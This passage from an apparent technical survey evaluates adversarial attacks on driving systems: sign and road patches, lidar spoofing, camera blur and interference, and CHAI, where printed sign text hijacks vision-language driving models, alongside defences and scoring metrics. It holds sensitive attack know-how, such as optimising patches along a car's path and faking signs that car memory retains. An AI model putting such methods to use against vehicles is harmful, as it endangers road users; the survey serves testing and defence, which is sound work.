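The zero results also depend on hard braking, since the quoted braking distances imply a deceleration of about 6 m/s². When Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car passed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Gentler braking raises the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign from further away, where the patch works better. The paper's claim that no earlier attack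 has any effect on the whole system is therefore too broad.

#### Aiming the patch at the distances that matter

The same study improved the attacks with SysAdv, which changes how the optimiser samples sign sizes for its training images. SysAdv uses only the sizes that appear in the camera image between the braking distance and the distance at which a clean sign is first detected. It samples each size as often as it would occur on a real approach.

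By the camera formula given earlier, the sign's size in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. A car at constant speed records the same number of frames per metre, so the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s². With the 333-pixel focal length from earlier sections, a 75 cm sign grows from 10 to 20 pixels over 12.5 metres, and from 20 to 40 over the next 6.25 metres. The earlier attacks sampled sizes uniformly, which gives the 20 to 40 pixel range twice as many training images as the 10 to 20 pixel range, when it should have half as many.

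Wang and colleagues tested SysAdv on three pairs of attack and detector, using only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. SysAdv raised the average miss rate from 55% to 74% and the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line from zero to 72%. The miss rate within the critical range rose from 31% to 69% and predicted the car's behaviour much better than the average miss rate did.

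Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. With a published T-shirt pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs without SysAdv and in 82% with it. The results include no runs without the pattern, so the car might have hit some of these pedestrians anyway.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that trackers and planners can also prevent attacks on cars that share sensor data with each other from causing unsafe driving. In one failed attack, the victim's software falsely detected another car cutting in, but the planner kept the victim's speed because that car appeared to be far enough ahead. In another, the attacker altered only every second frame, so the car they were trying to hide reappeared in the frames between. Other attempts ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

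### Route completion, infraction penalty and driving score

Whether a car passes a stop line is a yes-or-no question, but a whole route needs a measure that covers many kinds of failure. Most studies in the CARLA simulator take theirs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines three quantities:

- **Route completion (R)** is the percentage of the route's length that the car covers.
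- **Infraction penalty (P)** starts at 1 and is multiplied by a fixed coefficient for each infraction. Despite the name, a higher value is better.
- **Driving score** is R × P, with a maximum of 100.

Suppose a car covers 80% of its route, hits one vehicle (penalty factor 0.6) and runs one red light (penalty factor 0.7). The combined penalty is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the driving score is 80 × 0.42 = 33.6.

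Version 2.1 of the Leaderboard uses a different formula. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each infraction has a weight c, and the penalty is P = 1 / (1 + the sum of the weights). The same drive would have a penalty of 1 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.476 and a score of 38.1.

| Infraction | Coefficient in version 1.0 | Weight in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
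| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because competitors had found that they could score more by stopping early. For example, an agent that hits four vehicles, evenly spaced along the route, scores 13 under the old formula if it finishes and 18 if it stops halfway, after two collisions. It scores 26 and 21 respectively under the new formula. The studies below use version 1.0, so their scores are not comparable with those from version 2.1.

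A driving score is a poor measure of danger under either formula. A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40. Reports of an attack's effect should therefore list the infractions as well as the score.

### Patches against three unmodified agents

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches on three agents from the Leaderboard, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing the agents' code. All three rely on cameras and don't use lidar. Rails predicts steering, throttle and braking directly, NEAT predicts waypoints, and TCP predicts both.

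In this threat model, the attacker has the weights of the agent's network but no access to the agent's controllers, rules or GPS. The attacker can put a patch on the road, a sign or a building, but can't change it afterwards. The patch doesn't have to be inconspicuous, because the car has no human driver.

To make a patch, the researchers drove each agent through the location several times and recorded its camera images. They optimised the patch on these images using a loss designed for the attacker's goal, unlike the losses in the ART attacks in the previous section. For example, to stop an agent that predicts waypoints, the loss pulls all the waypoints towards the car. They loaded the finished patch into the simulated street while CARLA was running, so they didn't need the Unreal Engine editor, which had discouraged Piazzesi and colleagues from using patches.

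All the tests took place in Town02, at a straight road and a right-hand turn where all three agents normally drive without an infraction.

#### Stopping attacks

The patch on the straight road stopped all three agents, and none completed the route. In control tests with TCP, the car drove past a patch of random noise and past a patch that the researchers had optimised without adjusting for how colours look in the simulator. They repeated the TCP tests three times with the same outcome, but three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

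#### Steering attacks

The steering patches were meant to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road, and straight ahead at the turn. At first they all failed. They changed the direction that the TCP and NEAT networks planned, but hardly changed the steering commands.

Both agents have a rule that compares the predicted waypoints with the next GPS target point on the route. If the waypoints are too far off, the agent discards them and steers towards the target point. Wong and colleagues switched this rule off to find out how much it mattered. They also ran tests without a patch, in which they replaced the network's direction with a constant one, such as a left turn.

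| Source of the wrong direction | GPS rule | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | on | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Patch | off | **leaves lane** | stays in lane |
| Constant wrong direction | on | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Constant wrong direction | off | **leaves lane** | **leaves lane** |

With the rule on, no patch could have steered either car out of its lane at these locations, even if it gave the attacker complete control over the predicted direction.

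The patch against NEAT failed even with the rule off, so its failure needs a further explanation. Wong and colleagues suspect the PID controller, which calculates the steering from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The patch only weakened the right turn that NEAT's network predicted, and the controller may have smoothed out that change. The controller did pass on the constant wrong direction, so it offers no protection against a large, lasting error.

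Stopping the car was easier because the rule replaces the direction the network chooses but not the speed, which a patch could still reduce to zero.

An analysis of the Leaderboard's routes found that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in Town02. The rule may not be enough at the rest, which could be up to 70%, and the researchers attacked only two places. They report no steering attack on Rails, which doesn't use GPS target points and so would have shown what happens to an agent without the rule.

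#### How realistic the patches were

White-box access to the network is a strong assumption, although it is reasonable for an agent whose weights anyone can download. The lighting is a bigger problem. CARLA's daylight bleached the patches' colours, and after failing to compensate, the researchers switched off lighting effects on the patches. The patches then looked almost the same in sun and shade, unlike any printed patch. Their conclusion that an attacker can succeed by adjusting for lighting is therefore too strong.

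The patches were also large. The paper gives their size as 4 m² for stopping and 6 m² for steering, with two patches for each steering attack, though it may mean 4×4 and 6×6 metres. Even at 4 m², a stopping patch has about 44 times the area of the 30×30 cm print in the threat model from the second section. A patch of that size on a road would be easy to notice and remove.

### Blur, interference and ghost objects

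Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, gave the attacker less knowledge than Wong and colleagues did but far more control over the images. He can't read the agent's weights or send it queries, but he can alter the whole image from every camera. The study simulated three attacks:

- **Acoustic blur.** Sound disturbs the motion sensors of a camera's image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture.
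- **Electromagnetic interference.** A signal injected into the camera's circuits produces coloured strips in the image.
- **Ghost objects.** A digital attack adds faint patterns that make object detectors report things that aren't there. Each pixel value changes by at most 4 or 8.

The attacks targeted Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine cameras with lidar, but did not alter the lidar data. Each agent drove one 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA's Town01, with the attack applied to every frame, every 4th frame or every 11th frame (about twice a second at 20 frames per second).

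Without an attack, Transfuser had a driving score of 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives the scores under attack.

| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Transfuser, every 4th | Transfuser, every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Interfuser, every 4th | Interfuser, every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
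| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

The headline figure of a 99% drop in driving score comes from the worst results. Two of Transfuser's scores are close to zero, but the drives were very different. Under constant blur, the car covered 65% of the route, had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Under constant strong interference, it got stuck after about three metres without hitting anything.

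Blur did more damage to both agents the more often the attacker applied it. The other attacks did not follow this pattern. Strong interference in every 4th frame had no effect on Transfuser's score, but the same interference in every 11th frame led to three collisions. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the coloured strips only sometimes covered something important. They also write that the ghost-object attack gets stronger as ε grows, but this is true of only some comparisons. When the attack hit every 4th frame, Transfuser did much better with ε = 8 than with ε = 4.

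Chance alone may explain these irregularities. Each score appears to come from a single run, and one collision with a vehicle lowers the score for a completed route from 100 to 60. Repeated evaluations on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of long routes, typically differ by 5 to 7 points, according to the *FAQ* for a set of CARLA agents. Those scores cover the whole benchmark, and the score for a single route should vary more. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), versions of TransFuser scored an average of 39 in other towns, with a standard deviation of 9, so the perfect clean run here may have been partly luck.

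Interfuser's clean run had no infractions, but the car made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of 18 runs, three of them with a perfect score. The attack may have hidden whatever was making the car stop, or the clean run may just have been unusually slow. Several clean runs would have shown which explanation was right.

The broad result for Transfuser is better supported, because 16 of its 18 attacked runs scored below 100, including all six in which the attack hit only every 11th frame. The size of each effect and the ranking of the attacks remain uncertain. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) is sounder in this respect because it averages its closed-loop results over ten routes.

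Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's better results to its safety controller, which checks the planned action before the car carries it out. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by switching the controller off, the way Wong and colleagues did with the GPS rule. The two agents also have different networks, which could also explain the difference.

The attacks are less practical than the label "black-box" suggests. To hit every 4th frame, an attacker with a loudspeaker would have to repeatedly blur all the cameras for a twentieth of a second, in sync with the frames of a moving car. The ghost-object attacker needs access to the digital images, like the attacker in the second section who alters frames between the camera and the computer.

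#### A detector for the three attacks

AD² also proposes a detector of the same name. It takes the current and previous images from three cameras and checks whether the overlapping views agree and whether the scene changes smoothly. It then labels the current images as clean, blurred, disturbed by interference or altered with ghost objects. The detector is small and runs in 0.16 milliseconds.

The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. The detector classified every test sample correctly, while CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters, classified 98.1% correctly.

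The detector was tested on a new route but with the same three attacks it had trained on, so its perfect score is no evidence that it would detect a fourth. The nearest thing to a test on unseen attacks used two simpler methods that look for anything unusual without training on attacks. They detected blur but could not tell clean images from those with ghost objects.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attack either. They argue that an attacker would need extremely precise sound or radio signals to evade the detector. That may be true of the blur and interference attacks, but the ghost-object attacker writes pixel values directly and could optimise them to evade the detector as well.

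The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds with no attacker present. The researchers suggest that the car could stop safely after an alarm, but they haven't connected the detector to a driving agent, so its effect on the driving is unknown.

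### How the results fit together

Stop-sign attacks failed in every run of the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, patches could stop a car but not steer it, and blur caused 11 collisions in about 700 metres. These results don't contradict each other, because the attackers, agents and measures were all different.

The attackers controlled very different amounts of the image. A patch covers only part of the view, and the same pattern has to work from every distance, whereas Sahu and colleagues altered whole images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tried both approaches on the same planner, GTRS-Dense. Patches lowered its score by at most 3.3%, but digital attacks badly degraded its performance. The paper concludes that the planner isn't robust in general and that the patches did little because using a single pattern for all scenes is so restrictive.

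The agents had different safeguards, each of which protects only against certain errors. GPS target points help a car stay on its route. In tests reported in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, TransFuser and TCP steered back towards the next target point after being forced onto the pavement, while a version of TransFuser without the point's location got stuck. This may be why TransFuser mostly kept to its lane in the AD² tests. But a target point contains no information about other cars, so it can't prevent a collision with them. It can also cause errors. TransFuser and TCP sometimes planned a path off the road in a turn when the next point was far beyond the turn. The agent in the earlier ART experiment had no target points, which may have made it easier to drive off the road.

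Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same drive. With blur in every fourth frame, Transfuser averaged 13 cm from the centre of its lane, compared with 23 cm in its clean run. The blur therefore failed by the measure that Wong and colleagues used for steering attacks. But the car also had three collisions, and its driving score fell from 100 to 18.

If an attack has no effect on the car, the tester can find out why by recording the model's output, the command sent to the car and the car's position in every frame. If the output is the same as in the clean run, the attack didn't fool the model and needs the checks described earlier. If the output changes but the command doesn't, a controller or rule has blocked the change, and the tester can find out which by switching them off in turn. If the command changes too, the car may have avoided a crash only by chance, such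 as when the opposite lane was empty, and the tester should repeat the run with more traffic. Runs with a safeguard switched off should be reported in a separate table, because an attacker with a printed patch can't switch it off.

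## Testing on real vehicles and commercial systems

In a simulator, a tester can record what every part of the driving agent does and switch off one part at a time. This isn't possible with a production car because its maker keeps the models and code secret, so an outsider sees only what the dashboard shows and where the car goes. However, testing on a production car includes real sunlight, a printed attack pattern and software that the attacker has never seen.

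*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its printed signs consistently fooled a real car in realistic driving, although the researchers had no access to the car's recognition model. They tested only one system, so cars from other makers might have reacted differently.

### Sign patches on four production cars

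Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and reveal only that these are four of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The attacks were RP2, SIB and FTE, which the same lead author had used in the 2023 stop-sign simulation described in the previous section. The attacker uses a substitute detector (YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN) to compute a sticker, then prints it and puts it on a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They know nothing about the car's model and never query it. This attacker is similar to the printed-patch attacker in the earlier threat model.

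On sunny afternoons, the team drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The team judged only the display, so the test can show that an attack changed detection but not that it made the car move dangerously.

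Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits; C2 recognises both. The five car-sign pairs, three attacks and two substitutes give 30 combinations. The table shows the number of runs, out of three for each substitute, in which the sign stayed hidden.

| Car and sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | **3 of 6** | **3 of 6** | 0 of 6 |
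| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Every car displayed the clean signs in every run. The attacks worked in 6 of 90 runs (6.7%). The papers that introduced them had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

Those earlier rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it, but it never succeeded in these tests. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs when the substitute model was Faster R-CNN. It failed every time when the substitute was YOLO v5. The results were reversed for SIB, so a tester who had tried only one substitute would have missed one of the two successes.

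The 6.7% average is not very useful to a manufacturer, because an attacker can pick the patch that works. By that standard, C2's stop-sign recognition fails the test and the other four pairs pass. Wang and colleagues can only guess why C2 was easier to fool than most academic detectors. Its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or may be slow to adopt newer networks.

The zero success rates are also uncertain, because three failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The team argues that more runs would probably give the same results, since the car observes the sign many times on each approach. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely. A stored map can't explain the failures, because no map would include signs put up on a car park roof for an afternoon.

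The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The true share could be much smaller, because that figure counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested cars from only four, and it assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues also found that some of the cars kept a sign in memory after it was removed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after 60 seconds, and cleared it only when they passed the spot. C1 no longer had it in memory after 20 seconds. An ordinary object tracker keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

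With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed during the whole approach, because one short detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in a share f of the frames in each stretch. The study then estimates the chance of success as

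hidden sign: f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

fake sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

With five stretches and f = 0.5 in each, the attack that hides a sign succeeds in 3% of approaches and the attack that creates a fake sign succeeds in 97%. A test that averages over frames would give 50% for both.

The next table gives the results of the first formula (SysHA in the paper) for printed patches that the team computed with full knowledge of the detector. The middle columns show the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

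| Attack and detector | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The patch probably contributed little to RP2's perfect results beyond 20 metres, because YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign at that distance either in the 2023 study.

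The SysHA scores are rough because they depend on how long a car needs to store a sign. The number of stretches is m = d / (v · t), where d is the length of the approach, v the speed and t the storage time. At 30 mph, RP2's score would be 15% if t is one second and 2% if it is half a second. The published scores average over t from 0.05 to 1 second, but the car tests showed only that one second is enough. Multiplying the shares also treats the stretches as independent. If a patch that fools the detector in one stretch tends to fool it in the next, the true chance of hiding the sign is higher.

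**The same formula suggests that the slow rooftop test made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.** A 30-metre approach takes 13 seconds at 5 mph but only 2.2 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow car has six times as many chances to store the sign. If a patch works in 90% of frames and t is one second, it hides the sign in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and in 79% at 30 mph. Motion blur and other effects of speed could change these figures, but the failures at 5 mph do not prove that the same patches would fail at normal speed.

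Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on the cars. Their results fit this only partly, because C1 resisted every attack without a lasting memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, had one. Memory may have protected C3 and C4, or the patches may not have fooled their detectors. A tester could find out by parking each car at several distances from a patched sign and checking whether it stores the sign. If it does so at every distance, the patch doesn't fool the detector, and memory isn't needed to explain the attack's failure.

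Fake signs look like the bigger risk for a car with such a memory. With SIB's designs and unfamiliar academic detectors, the estimated success rate is 64.2% for faking a stop sign and 12.4% for hiding one. Even crude fakes may be enough, since a refinement that raised the per-frame success rate of RP2's fake signs by about 22% raised the estimate with memory only from 98.2% to 100%. The team didn't show fake signs to the four cars, so this prediction still needs testing on real vehicles.

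### Stickers and patches on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road made a production Tesla on Autopilot enter the oncoming lane. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the attack used three inconspicuous stickers.

The knowledge behind the attack was harder to get. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the lab had root access to the Autopilot computer, which gave it full control over the software. The lab had at first judged the lane recognition to be robust because it coped well with broken or covered lane lines, but marks designed to mislead it could still do so.

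Tesla replied that tricking Autopilot with stickers on the road was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. This argument holds only if the driver has enough time to react. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also considered the demonstration outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

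Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, measured how quickly an attack can make OpenPilot leave its lane. Their attacker knows the whole lane-centring system and basic data such as the car's wheelbase, and has camera recordings of the target road. The attacker places a printed patch on the road that looks like a dirty repair. On images from 80 real drives, with the patch added digitally, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases. OpenPilot left the lane after 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers take as a driver's average reaction time. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel may be faster, but Tesla's argument looks weak for a system like OpenPilot.

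The patch has to be long because OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering angle can change. Fooling the system for one camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph, so the attack must keep working while the car turns and its view of the road shifts. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's path while they optimised the patch. They compared this method with expectation over transformation, which averages over random views and is available in toolkits such as ART.

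| Length of patch | Optimised along the car's path | Optimised over random views |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% |

A tester who used only the standard method with a 12-metre patch would have concluded that OpenPilot was safe from this attacker. False straight lane lines of the same length, similar to Tencent's stickers, succeeded in only 2.5% of cases. Tencent may have needed so little material because it used a stretch of road without lane lines, though the two cars also ran different software.

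#### From the print to the crash

Sato and colleagues tested each step between the printed patch and a collision, but never all of them together. They first printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. With the patch, the steering command was 24.5° to the left, close to the expected 23.4°. Without it, the command was 0.9° to the right. The patch still produced commands between 20° and 24° under 12 lighting conditions, the brightest at 1,210 lux. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny car park roof, so the miniature test doesn't cover direct sunlight.

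In a simulator, a car running OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, but the patch was 70 metres long. The researchers also installed OpenPilot on a real Toyota Camry and drove it at 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all 10 runs with the attack and in none of the 10 runs without it. In this test, the researchers fed false lane positions into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, partly because they had no private test track where they could place one. They acknowledge that a complete test on a real road is still missing.

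The Camry test is more informative about the car's other safety features. Automatic emergency braking never triggered, and the collision warning triggered in only 5 of the 10 runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Cardboard boxes may be a poor test of emergency braking, since a system built to detect vehicles and people could ignore them. The lane departure warning failed for a more general reason, which is that it uses the same lane detection as the steering. An attack that misdirects the steering therefore also prevents the warning.

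### Hiding a car from a moving lidar

The point-cloud attacks in the simulation framework described earlier need access to the car's data, whereas a lidar spoofer sends laser pulses into the sensor from outside. In earlier hardware tests, the target moved at 5 km/h at most and the attacker was no more than 15 metres away. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that uses an infrared camera to find a lidar, then follows it and aims at it from 110 metres.

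The attacker needs custom optics and electronics and a straight, flat road, and must know the lidar's height on the car. Some newer lidars check whether an echo carries the timing pattern of their own pulses, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. The attacker must also know something about the sensor's scan timing to defeat this check.

The basic attack removed objects at least 96% of the time against a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, until the vehicle was 20 metres away. To stop in that distance, the vehicle would have to brake hard immediately, at about 7 m/s². The version for lidars with fingerprinting succeeded every time, but only until the vehicle was 40 metres away. If the object then reappears, the vehicle can stop by braking at about 3.5 m/s², so on these figures fingerprinting could still prevent a crash.

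The crash happened in a separate test, in which a small vehicle controlled by Autoware failed to detect a mock car and drove into it. According to Sato and colleagues' project website, this removal attack took place at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The study therefore shows that the attack works on a fast-moving sensor and that it can make a self-driving vehicle crash, but it doesn't show both in one run.

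Whether the same would happen to a robotaxi depends on its other sensors. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, such an attack leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the fusion of sensor data and the attack continues almost without a break while the object is close. A vehicle that brakes when its cameras or radar detect an obstacle would prevent the attack from causing a collision this way.

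Other researchers have used lidar spoofing to make a vehicle miscalculate its position. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. The method often fails where the lidar can detect many landmarks. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that false points that change over time work much better in cities and inside buildings.

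*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used only flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, which made objects appear or disappear and led Autoware to drive dangerously. Mirrors need no electronics and don't have to be aimed at a moving sensor, so a feasibility rating based on laser devices would be too low for this attack.

### Other recent tests

Several newer attacks have been tried only on small vehicles or on a detector outside the car's own system. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's vehicle carries a screen that displays patches to the car behind it. The target was a Donkey Car, a small model car driven indoors by TCP, one of the agents in the previous section's simulator tests.

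Another attack, CHAI, uses signs with written commands to mislead models that process both images and text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives a success rate of 81.8% against DriveLM, a research system. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, describes tests in simulation and on a miniature car, and writes that existing autonomous vehicles are not necessarily in danger yet. Small details such as colour could determine whether the attack worked. The word "Proceed" had no effect in black on neon green but worked in yellow on a darker green.

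*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) used a real car only to carry a phone at about 7 km/h while it filmed a pedestrian, and the detector did not control the car. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but did not detect them at all when they wore a printed A4 patch.

An attack on depth perception may be even simpler. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) warns that black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, reports on an attack that requires touching the car to put tape over a camera or lidar.

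No measured result in this section comes from a commercial robotaxi. For driver assistance, the best evidence is still the test of four cars from 2023 and 2024, and their makers may have changed the software since.

### Losses between the simulator and the road

These studies make it possible to quantify some of the reasons an attack weakens when it is transferred to a real car.

| Cause | Measured on | Before | After |
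|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and camera together | road patch at 1:12 scale | 23.4° of steering | 24.5° |
| Distance | FTE patch on a stop sign, YOLO v5 | 89% of frames at 0–5 m | 3% at 15–20 m |
| Unknown model, lane detection | three versions of OpenPilot's network | at least 90% | 63% |
| Unknown model, stop signs | three patches, six other detectors | 64% of frames | 39% |
| Memory | the same patches and six detectors | 39% of frames | 13% of approaches (calculated) |
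| All causes together | three attacks on four production cars | 52% in the original papers | 7% of runs |

A tester can't multiply these losses together to predict the result on a new car, because they come from different attacks and overlap. The 64% figure is also somewhat too high because it includes distances at which YOLO v2 misses even clean signs.

Printing did not weaken the attack in the one test that measured this, although researchers have worked hard on printable colours. That test used a stationary camera indoors, so printing may still weaken attacks in sunlight or when the camera is on a moving car. The system's memory and the attacker's lack of knowledge of its model weakened the attacks far more. A tester with a printed patch should therefore spend time on extra substitute models and measure success per vehicle approach instead of per frame.

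No test separated the effect of the camera's own processing, such as automatic exposure and compression, from the effect of the print, and nobody drove a production car past the same patch at several speeds. The losses from camera processing and speed therefore remain unmeasured. The lidar attack worked at 60 km/h, but it used a laser that follows its target, so the result is weak evidence of how a fixed sticker would perform at that speed.

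### Evidence of malicious use

Researchers carried out all the attacks above. Tesla stated in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent Keen Security Lab's report, but that statement is seven years old and covers only one manufacturer and one set of attacks. The 2022 search of the AI Incident Database, described in the second section, found no real incident either.

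Such attacks would be easy to overlook. If a car fails to display a stop sign, the driver will usually brake anyway and may never wonder why the car missed it. A patch may be gone before anyone inspects the sign, and a laser leaves no trace. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack, and no evidence that an attempt would fail. The monitoring that UN Regulation 155 requires could provide better evidence if manufacturers keep the camera images from the seconds before an incident.

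## Testing the defences that the libraries supply

A manufacturer whose car fails a patch test can look for a fix in the libraries. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) alone lists 29 defence modules on its home page. Researchers developed most of the evasion defences for small changes spread over a single image, so a tester has to check whether a defence works at all and whether it works against the attacker in the threat model.

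### Preprocessing the input

Preprocessing aims to remove whatever the attacker added to the image. Feature squeezing, one of the simplest methods, stores each pixel value with fewer bits. For values from 0 to 1 and b bits, Nicolae and colleagues give the formula

x ← ⌊x · (2ᵇ − 1)⌋ / (2ᵇ − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With four bits, the permitted values are 17 grey levels apart. Both 0.50 and 0.53 become 7/15, so an attacker who changes one into the other achieves nothing.

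However, a change from 0.53 to 0.54 crosses a step and grows from about 2.5 grey levels to 17. If an attacker raises every value by 8 levels, about 8 in 17 of them cross a step and move by 17, so the average change is still 8. Rounding therefore gives little protection against an attack that adds up tiny shifts over many pixels, like the one on the linear model in the first section.

Other preprocessors blur or rebuild the image. Spatial smoothing replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated odd pixels. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits them. PixelDefend uses a neural network to move the image closer to normal images. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* shows how to use ART's JPEG defence with an object detector and compare quality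 settings under attack.

None of these defences works very well against a printed patch. A median filter three pixels wide leaves the inside of a 20-pixel patch almost unchanged if the patch is made up of large blobs of colour, which the texture penalty described earlier produces.

The default settings also need checking. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation for *art.defences.preprocessor* lists a default of eight bits for feature squeezing, which has no effect on an ordinary 8-bit image. For most preprocessors, the documentation also includes a reminder to keep the limitations of defences in mind.

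### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 network, the objective is

min over θ of the mean over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part looks for the change δ that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on these altered images. In practice, the program runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the weights once. With ten PGD steps per batch, training needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as usual.

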